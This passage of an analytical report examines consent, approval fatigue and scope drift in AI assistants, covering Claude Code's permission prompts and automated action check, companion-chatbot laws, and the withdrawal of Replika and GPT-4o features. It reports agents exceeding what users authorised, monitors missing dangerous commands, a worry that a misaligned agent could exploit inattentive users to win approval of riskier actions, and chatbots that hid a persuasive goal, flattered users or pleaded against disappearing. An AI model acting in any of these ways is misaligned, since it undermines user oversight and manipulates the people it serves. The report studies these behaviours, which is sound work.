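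The European Union has started to treat the number of consent requests as a problem in itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. It would require websites to let people refuse with a single click and, as Euronews (2026) reported, to wait six months before asking the same question again. It would also let people set their preferences once, in the browser, for every site to follow. In June 2026 the Council, which represents the member governments, removed the browser setting from its version, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The campaign group noyb blamed lobbying by Google and noted that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position.

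Under a similar rule for AI assistants, if Denise turned down a longer memory in August, the provider could not ask her again until February. But the rule would only limit how often the provider could repeat the same question, so a provider with ten purposes could still ask ten questions.

### Approval prompts in a coding agent

The most direct recent evidence about AI comes from Claude Code, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, originally set it to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

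A perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

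Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Early in a session the rate was about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts it was about 5%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 89% of them however long the session had lasted. Applied to 100 dangerous requests, those rates give:

| Reviewer | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17 | 83 |
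| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| Automated check | 89 | 11 |

Testers let through 83 of every 100 dangerous commands near the start of a session and 95 late in it, so repetition within the session accounts for only about an eighth of the late failures. Some testers may have been habituated before the study, since professionals could have already clicked through many such prompts.

The students in the app store did far better at the start, refusing 87% of risky apps. They knew which permissions to refuse, and the warnings were phrases like "Delete your photos". The testers had to judge computer commands, which are harder to read, and nobody had told them what to look for. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that asking less often will not help much if people don't know what a bad request looks like.

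Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This is an imperfect measure of attention, because someone may reject a sound plan to get a different one. Still, it shows that people who approve almost every action will often say no when asked about what they want done. Asking Denise whether the assistant should keep answering the school at all would be more like presenting a plan than like asking her to approve one more email.

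There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to defend a product change, and benefits if people leave its agent running for longer. The testers were not guarding their own work, so they had less reason to look hard, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The true rate for people protecting their own files could be several times higher than 5% and still fall well short of careful review.

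### Fatigue or earned trust

Frequent prompts also give people a reason to hand over more authority. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had switched prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at least once. Many of the standing rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Each click on "don't ask again" covers one kind of command, and a user may never review the combined permissions. Prompts meant to keep the agent's authority narrow have therefore contributed to scope drift.

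Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had described the same move away from approval prompts more favourably. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops. Anthropic described this as trust building gradually, as users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. It argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

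There is some evidence that the trust was earned. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It makes sense to check a program less as its work improves. Software is also easy to test afterwards, whereas Denise cannot unsend an email to her landlord.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input, and that new users start with approvals partly because that was the default. About a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users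 leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. People who never came to trust the program may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

Someone who has stopped checking routine work because they have good reason to trust the agent should still notice when it proposes something out of character, but someone who approves out of habit and fatigue will often miss it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers notice, using harmless proposals that contain a material mistake and that the system blocks before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject. It adds that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration suggests.

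Denise approved the assistant's drafts for two weeks in April before letting it send replies by itself. She might have read every draft, corrected the first few and found nothing wrong with the last twenty, in which case she based her decision on evidence. Or she might have stopped reading on the third day and changed the setting to get rid of the prompts. The provider could get some idea of which happened from how long she spent on each draft and whether she changed anything. It should not test her by planting mistakes in her job applications, at least without her agreement.

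Even when an assistant has earned a user's trust, that trust applies to a particular kind of work. Thirty good replies to recruiters give her evidence about the next such reply, but little about how the assistant would handle a dispute over rent. She may still approve its messages to her landlord out of habit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also raises the worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit such disengagement, gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions.

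### From asking permission to a protective rule

Anthropic decided to stop asking most of the time. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans ran by default in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the check. Reading files and making edits inside the user's project require no review. Most other actions go to a separate AI model, which sees what the user has written and what the agent is about to do. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks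 in a row, or twenty in one session, the approval prompts come back.

With a protective rule, part of the user's protection no longer depends on consent. When a prompt asks for approval, the user authorises each action and takes some responsibility for it. A protective rule stops certain actions even if the user is bored or has stopped paying attention during a long session, much as wiring regulations protect tenants who never look at the fuse box.

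In the experiment, human approval added almost nothing to the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and the harm was graded by another AI model.

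The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

The check also has to decide what the user's words authorised, which is the same problem as deciding whether "just help me with my life" covers a quarrel. Anthropic instructs the check to read such words narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (old parallel versions of some code) does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger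 but accepted something the user had said or approved earlier, such as a single similar action, as permission.

Users can also lose control when an automatic reviewer replaces frequent prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval" for a tool, and an automatic reviewer still approved the creation of an email draft without telling them. They found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar reviewer, but it was off by default and had its own switch. A person who picks "Needs approval" will reasonably believe that the assistant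 asks her every time. If some approvals are automatic, she needs to be told, or she will think she is supervising actions she never sees.

Such rules are most useful where nearly everyone would agree that the result is harmful. A rule could stop the assistant from giving notice on Denise's flat, or from sending her son's medical details to a recruiter, without requiring her to approve every routine reply. No such rule could settle whether the assistant should go on being her confidant, because some users would be glad of that and others appalled. Questions like this are rare enough that answering them need not wear her out. But if the provider presents one in the same box, with the same two buttons, as the forty email approvals she tapped through that week, she may well tap yes to it too.

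## Laws that require reminders during a conversation

Most laws on companion chatbots require the provider to show an identity reminder, a notice telling users that they are talking to software and not to a person. Some also require the provider to repeat it at fixed intervals. Users have nothing to decide, so they can't tap yes by mistake, though they could easily stop reading the notice.

### Every three hours

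New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It requires companies that operate AI companions to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do this at the start of an interaction, though one opening notice a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The rule covers adults as well as children, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

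Denise would see the notice only if her assistant counts as an AI companion. Under AGORA's text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a companion must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed primarily to improve efficiency or to help with research or technical work. Denise's assistant remembers her and discusses her marriage, but it is probably exempt if its provider sells it as a productivity tool. Scope drift would not change that, because the exemption depends on how the provider designed and marketed the product, not on how she came to use it.

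California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, instead defines companion chatbots by what they can do. They give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, so Denise's assistant may well count.

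Denise would still get no reminder. In California, an operator must notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and she has always known she is talking to a chatbot. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in July 2025, required reminders every three hours without limiting them to minors (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025).

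Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, some only at the start of a conversation and others throughout a long one. The twelve laws also require providers to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

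### Limits on time and memory

California and New York have since passed laws that rely less on reminders. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that even OpenAI supported it.

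The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day. The chatbot also may not, by default, use a child's past conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must give all of them the same protections.

SB 1119 also deletes the three-hour rule for minors. Operators must instead tell children that they are talking to AI and repeat this "periodically" in long conversations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Eichen and Leong note that most of the new duties begin on 1 July. California therefore appears not to require repeated reminders for minors during the six months in between.

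Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It leaves the state's existing reminders in place and bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot feels human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. One of the bans, set out in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session.

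This law would apply to an assistant like Denise's. It covers generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, and it exempts a work tool offered to the public only if the tool cannot respond on other topics. It would affect Denise even though she is an adult, because an operator may provide the banned features only after checking a user's age by an approved method. If she lived in New York, she would have to pass an age check before the assistant could use on Tuesday what she said about her marriage on Monday. The check would establish that she is an adult, but not whether she wanted the assistant to remember what she said.

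Some of the bans may be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). For example, an assistant that tells a fifteen-year-old her essay is excellent could be flattering her or giving an accurate assessment.

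### China's rules on dependence

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to users of all ages. Providers must tell users they are dealing with AI. If a provider finds that someone is becoming excessively dependent or addicted, it must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up window, that AI is generating the content. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as required only for users who show signs of dependence, but the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains no such limit.

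China's AI companion rules exclude work assistants only if those assistants involve no ongoing emotional interaction. An assistant could therefore start outside the rules and come under them as its emotional role grew. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), a writing assistant can become a confidant, and the rules provide no clear way to classify a product that is both.

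Other provisions forbid providers from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This seems to forbid many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. A provider must also assess the safety of its service when new technology changes it significantly, much as a researcher must report an amendment to a study. However, the provider sends this assessment to the regulator, not to the user.

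| Law | Who gets repeated notices | When | What the notice is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | All users of AI companions | At the start, up to once a day, then every three hours | The user is not talking to a human |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours | The chatbot is not human; take a break |
| California, SB 1119 | Children, and everyone if the operator does not determine ages | "Periodically" in long conversations | The user is dealing with AI |
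| China | Users who seem excessively dependent | When the provider notices | AI is generating the content |
| China | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | Time spent |

### What a clock cannot detect

An identity reminder informs Denise that she is talking to an AI, which has been true since January. A scope notice would inform her of how the relationship has changed. For example, she set up the assistant for job applications, but it now answers her landlord and keeps a record of her marriage, and she talks to it every night. Elapsed time can trigger an identity reminder because the message is equally true at any hour. A scope notice needs to follow a change, since otherwise it would contain nothing new.

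Suppose New York's first law did cover Denise's assistant, and she talked to it for forty minutes on each of the 62 nights of July and August. She would talk to it for about 41 hours in total, but if each night counts as a separate interaction, she would never reach the three-hour reminder. She would see the same opening notice 62 times and, because people quickly get used to repeated warnings, would probably stop noticing it. The notice would not mention her marriage, her email or the assistant's memory. The three-hour reminder is designed for someone who talks all evening, so it can miss scope drift that takes place in short conversations over many months.

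China's dependence rule comes closer to a scope notice because a change in the person triggers it, but the required message is still about the AI's identity. A provider that noticed Denise returning every night would have to tell her that AI was writing the replies, but not that her nightly visits had prompted the warning.

Reminders triggered by a change in use have drawbacks that timed reminders avoid. The provider would have to analyse Denise's midnight messages to notice that her use had shifted from letters to her marriage. It would also have to decide which changes matter, and a regulator would find that decision harder to check than whether a notice appeared after three hours. These are good reasons for a legislature to start with timed reminders, but an identity reminder does not replace a scope notice.

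### The case for interrupting people

Lawmakers want reminders to interrupt people as well as inform them. Hochul's announcement, published by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists New York's notices under the instruction to "interrupt extended use". A notice can interrupt someone who already knows what it says, and a person interrupted at two in the morning may decide to go to bed. California's reminder to minors explicitly suggests a break. The pop-up messages used in gambling offer a comparison for judging whether interruptions change what people do.

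Lawmakers were also responding to deaths. The July 2025 California analysis describes SB 243 as a response to the risk of emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots answer people who talk about suicide or self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, who sponsored S9051B in the New York Assembly, cited Adam Raine's death and told colleagues that they could no longer tell parents they were not taking children's safety seriously. Reminders cost providers almost nothing. Children may also be less sure than adults of what a chatbot is, and waiting for long trials would leave them unprotected.

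The case for reminders is strongest for people who are confused, very young or absorbed in a long session. It gives less reason to expect reminders to prevent attachment in someone like Denise, who knows she is confiding in software and usually stops after forty minutes.

### Why a reminder might fail or hurt

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged the use of reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and an interview with Campos-Castillo by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, set out their reasoning, which has five premises:

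1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbots are not human.
2. Knowing this does not stop them from becoming strongly attached.
3. People confide in chatbots partly because software will not judge them, tease them or turn others against them.
4. Confiding in a companion strengthens attachment.
5. Some people who get support from a chatbot are also saddened that it is not human.

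Laestadius and Campos-Castillo conclude from the first two premises that reminders may not prevent dependence. They use the third and fourth to suggest that reminders could increase dependence, and the fifth to suggest that reminders could make an isolated person feel more alone.

The first two premises have reasonable support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite several studies of people who formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were artificial. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose participants knew they were talking to an AI model, fits this. There is also evidence for the third and fourth premises. Users describe the lack of judgement as a reason to confide, and social penetration theory describes the link between disclosure and closeness that the fourth premise states.

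The conclusion that reminders increase attachment is less well supported than its premises. If Denise already knows that the assistant is software, a notice gives her no new reason to trust it with a secret. The first premise, that people already know this, therefore makes reminders look both useless and less dangerous. A reminder could still affect people by bringing this fact to mind at a particular moment, but the premises do not show that it would lead them to confide more.

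The worry about distress does not face this difficulty, because a reminder of something people already know can still hurt them. A widow knows that her husband is dead and may still be upset by a letter addressed to him. Research on what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call a "bittersweet paradox" supports the claim that some users feel such sadness, but it does not establish how often a notice triggers it or whether it lasts.

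Their most serious warning is that a reminder might encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died and whose notebooks repeatedly referred to "shifting" to another reality, but says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. These cases cannot show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts, but they are a good reason not to send a routine notice to someone in acute distress. New York's three-hour rule makes no exception for such people.

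New York's law requires only that users be told they are not communicating with a human. An earlier State Senate bill would have required a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type. Higley's interview mistakenly attributes that requirement to the enacted law. A lonely person might well find the enacted law's shorter message easier to bear.

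Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want research into when providers should send or withhold them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign regular users to different reminders or to none, then track their attachment, distress and use for months.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether the content of a notice matters. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade on them. The chatbot was instructed to persuade participants with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their support for the policy before and after a conversation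 of two to six turns.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group (509 people) saw no notice. The second (494 people) saw a card labeled "AI-generated" before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third (497 people) saw a card with the same label that also quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone.

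Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among people who saw the AI label. After adjustment, the difference between these groups was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Among people who saw the chatbot's instructions, support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

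The AI label most likely failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Missing the label does not explain the failure, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. In every group, 98% to 99% of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. This directly supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's first premise, at least among adults who take online surveys. For a service with a million users, the other 1% or 2% would be 10,000 to 20,000 people, though some of the wrong answers were probably careless clicks.

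In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This rule can protect people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that it will do little to change a chatbot's influence on people who already know it is one.

A more useful notice would therefore tell someone like Denise something that she doesn't know and that bears on her decision. It might tell her that the provider has kept what she said about her husband, that this can affect the emails the assistant writes, or that the provider tuned the assistant to seem warm so that users would return. The last is closest to what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, because it discloses a purpose. Their experiment only indirectly supports showing her a list of stored memories,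 which would be a different kind of disclosure.

There are other reasons not to treat one political conversation as a guide to a relationship of many months. The participants had no history with the chatbot and nothing to lose by distrusting it. Denise can weigh an unwelcome disclosure against months of good advice, and she may need the assistant's help to answer the school the next morning. Participants who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. That hardly matters with an unfamiliar campaign chatbot, but losing warmth towards a confidant could be painful. The experiment also required everyone to complete at least two rounds of conversation, so it could not test whether a notice makes people stay away. Each person saw the notice in only one conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that its effect may weaken with repetition.

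A notice about purpose also depends on its writer's honesty. The researchers could quote the chatbot's actual instructions because they had written them. A provider could truthfully say that the same warmth makes the assistant "more supportive" without telling Denise much about why it was there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

They counted a smaller change of opinion as success, but a scope notice cannot be judged that way. If Denise learned how much the assistant had stored and decided to keep talking to it, the notice might still have worked.

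## Changes the company imposes

A provider can also change the assistant without asking anyone, leaving Denise to find out when she next opens it. A change is a renegotiation only if she can refuse it and keep what she had. Suppose the provider offers in August to lengthen the assistant's memory, and she declines. If the assistant keeps working as it did in July, the provider has renegotiated with her. If she can avoid the longer memory only by closing her account, the change is unilateral, even if the provider announces it courteously and gives her a month to prepare.

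Unilateral changes can widen or narrow the scope, and people have different grounds for complaint in each case. If a provider begins training its models on Denise's midnight conversations, it needs permission that she has not given. It can end those conversations without her permission, because companies are generally free to stop offering a service. If it ends them carelessly, her complaint is more like that of a patient whose doctor drops her halfway through treatment.

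### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, in every country without warning users. Chatbots that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

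De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, with no such rise in the same weeks of 2022. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Many people were also complaining as customers, since posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

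These figures describe the mood of a forum, where upset people post more. The software that sorted the posts also made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had marked as sad and found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 tied the sadness to losing the chatbot altogether.

To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. One group imagined that the companion stayed the same, and the other that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. Half of each group also read that they could restore the original. Everyone then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

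| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but did not remove it. Among people whose companion had not changed, the same offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. In another experiment with 302 users, even improvements caused some mourning. Users rated their mourning at 14 when they imagined no change, 21 when they imagined a companion that understood language better, and 40 when they imagined one that could now love hundreds of other users at once. Imagined losses are a rough guide to real ones, but a provider should not assume that users will lose nothing from a change it calls an upgrade.

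### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and cut most ChatGPT users off from GPT-4o, the model they had been talking to, with little warning. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI made the old model available again as a legacy option. It returned within days, but only for paying subscribers, so free users who wanted to refuse the change had to pay. In late January 2026, OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead. By comparison, Anthropic left two months between announcing the end of three Claude 3 models in 2025 and shutting off access to them, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

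*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, examined how people with ChatGPT companions responded to the first withdrawal. It drew on 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13, none of whom had set out to find a partner in an AI. A third of the forum's discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them. The forum's tone had been growing slowly more positive. It changed little on the day GPT-5 arrived, but from then on it grew more negative and more powerless. This looks more like a lasting loss of confidence than a burst of anger, although OpenAI also added safety restrictions that autumn, which may account for part of the change.

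Lee and colleagues describe these people as negotiating with the platform, though OpenAI took no part and users could only try to influence the software. They wrote standing instructions for how the companion should behave and kept documents of their shared history. After an update, they repeated "anchor" phrases to bring back its familiar manner. One participant wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off a safety filter. When nothing worked, many copied their records to a rival service such as Claude, Grok or Gemini. One person who moved accepted that the companion "would be a little bit different". Some chatbots had encouraged the move with messages about panic or a fear of disappearing.

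Not everyone wanted the old model back. One survey respondent was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

The researchers found that updates rarely ended these relationships, and they doubt that restrictions are the best way to protect people who are determined to get around them. The finding should be discounted somewhat because they recruited mainly in communities for people with AI companions. Someone who gave up in August, or felt relieved, would probably have left before the survey began in the autumn. If Denise got around a restriction by copying her history to a second service, two companies would hold the story of her marriage, so a change meant to narrow the assistant's emotional role would have spread her private information more widely.

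### A safer scope can still do harm

Companies have good reasons for many of these changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Companies made half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. In 20 cases the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

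For 19 of the changes, the researchers had enough Reddit posts to compare the 90 days before with the two weeks after. They used software to detect distress and adjusted for trends in three unrelated forums. When an average change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds for stress rose by about 6%. Suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though that estimate is less certain. The jump in posts expressing loneliness was much larger after changes that came with no practical help.

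The study is observational, and its list is weighted towards changes that people had complained about, but it gives reason to think that how a company makes a change affects how much it hurts. Advance notice made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction. The case of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down after about a week's warning, makes this less surprising. Its users had a chance to say goodbye, but Jaime Banks, who studied them, still told Scientific American of "deep grief". Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached users. A warning probably helps most when it also gives users something they can do about the loss.

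Temporarily losing an AI assistant can also be good for people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, spent more time with people, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back. Some had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But the participants had agreed to stop and knew when they could start again, and 84.4% of them used AI mostly for productivity. The results suggest Denise might be better off with fewer midnight conversations, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if the provider ended those conversations without warning.

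Suppose the provider reasonably decides that an assistant for letters and email should not also be anyone's confidant, and changes the model. That night Denise types a line about her husband and gets a polite refusal and a helpline number. The new scope may well be safer over a year, but that night she has lost her only listener, and she may take the refusal as a judgement on what she wrote. She also discovers the change at the worst moment, when she is confiding in the assistant, because editing a letter would never have revealed it. ChatGPT's users complained of something similar when OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model partway through.

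Psychotherapists may end a client's treatment without her consent, but the American Psychological Association's code normally requires them to discuss the ending with her first and suggest other sources of help where appropriate. An AI provider could meet a modest version of that duty by announcing a change in advance, letting people keep their conversations, and reducing the assistant's warmth gradually. The same applies when a government requires the change. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void" after China's rules against inducing emotional dependence took effect in July.

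### Changes that cannot wait

Providers can fairly reply that some changes are too urgent for any of this. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Asking each user to agree first would have been a mistake, since the people most taken in by the flattery would have been the most likely to refuse. Providers also shouldn't wait for consent to fix a security hole or a model that encourages self-harm. Similarly, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without her consent when delay would endanger her, but they may do only what cannot wait and must ask her about the rest when she wakes.

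Luka had a real but limited reason to change Replika urgently. The Italian order set a 20-day deadline and concerned Italians' data and access by minors, but Luka immediately removed the feature for adults everywhere. The company may not have been able to tell adults from children reliably, which would justify suspending the feature while it improved its age checks, but not leaving users uncertain about why the change had happened or how long it would last.

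A company can give users time to adjust even when it removes a feature because of a grave safety concern. Character.AI came under pressure in the courts and from regulators after one of its users, aged 14, died by suicide. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. Some young users still found the loss very distressing, and if the conversations were dangerous, the delay exposed teenagers to them for several more weeks. OpenAI had no comparable emergency when it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 as part of a product launch. It restored the model within days, which showed that it could have kept GPT-4o running alongside the new model from the start.

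### New uses for old conversations

Urgency is a much weaker excuse for widening what a provider may do with people's data, since users rarely come to harm if training starts a month later. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would begin training its models on conversations from its free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. Until then, it had not done so by default. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* set out the choice:

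- Notice: existing users saw a pop-up in the app, and Anthropic published an explanation.
- Default: the switch that allowed training was already on. TechCrunch reported that it was small and sat below a prominent "Accept" button.
- Deadline: users first had until 28 September to decide, which Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could go on using Claude.
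- Cost of refusing: none in service. Anthropic would normally keep the conversations of people who refused for 30 days after deletion, as before, and those of people who agreed for up to five years.

This change was much closer to renegotiation than either withdrawal of GPT-4o, because a person could say no and keep the same assistant. The weak point was the default setting, because people tend to leave such settings as they find them, as in the cookie experiment by Utz and colleagues. Someone in Denise's position could easily have pressed "Accept" at midnight without noticing the switch. The change covered old conversations only if the user resumed them, but a person with one long-running conversation does that every night.

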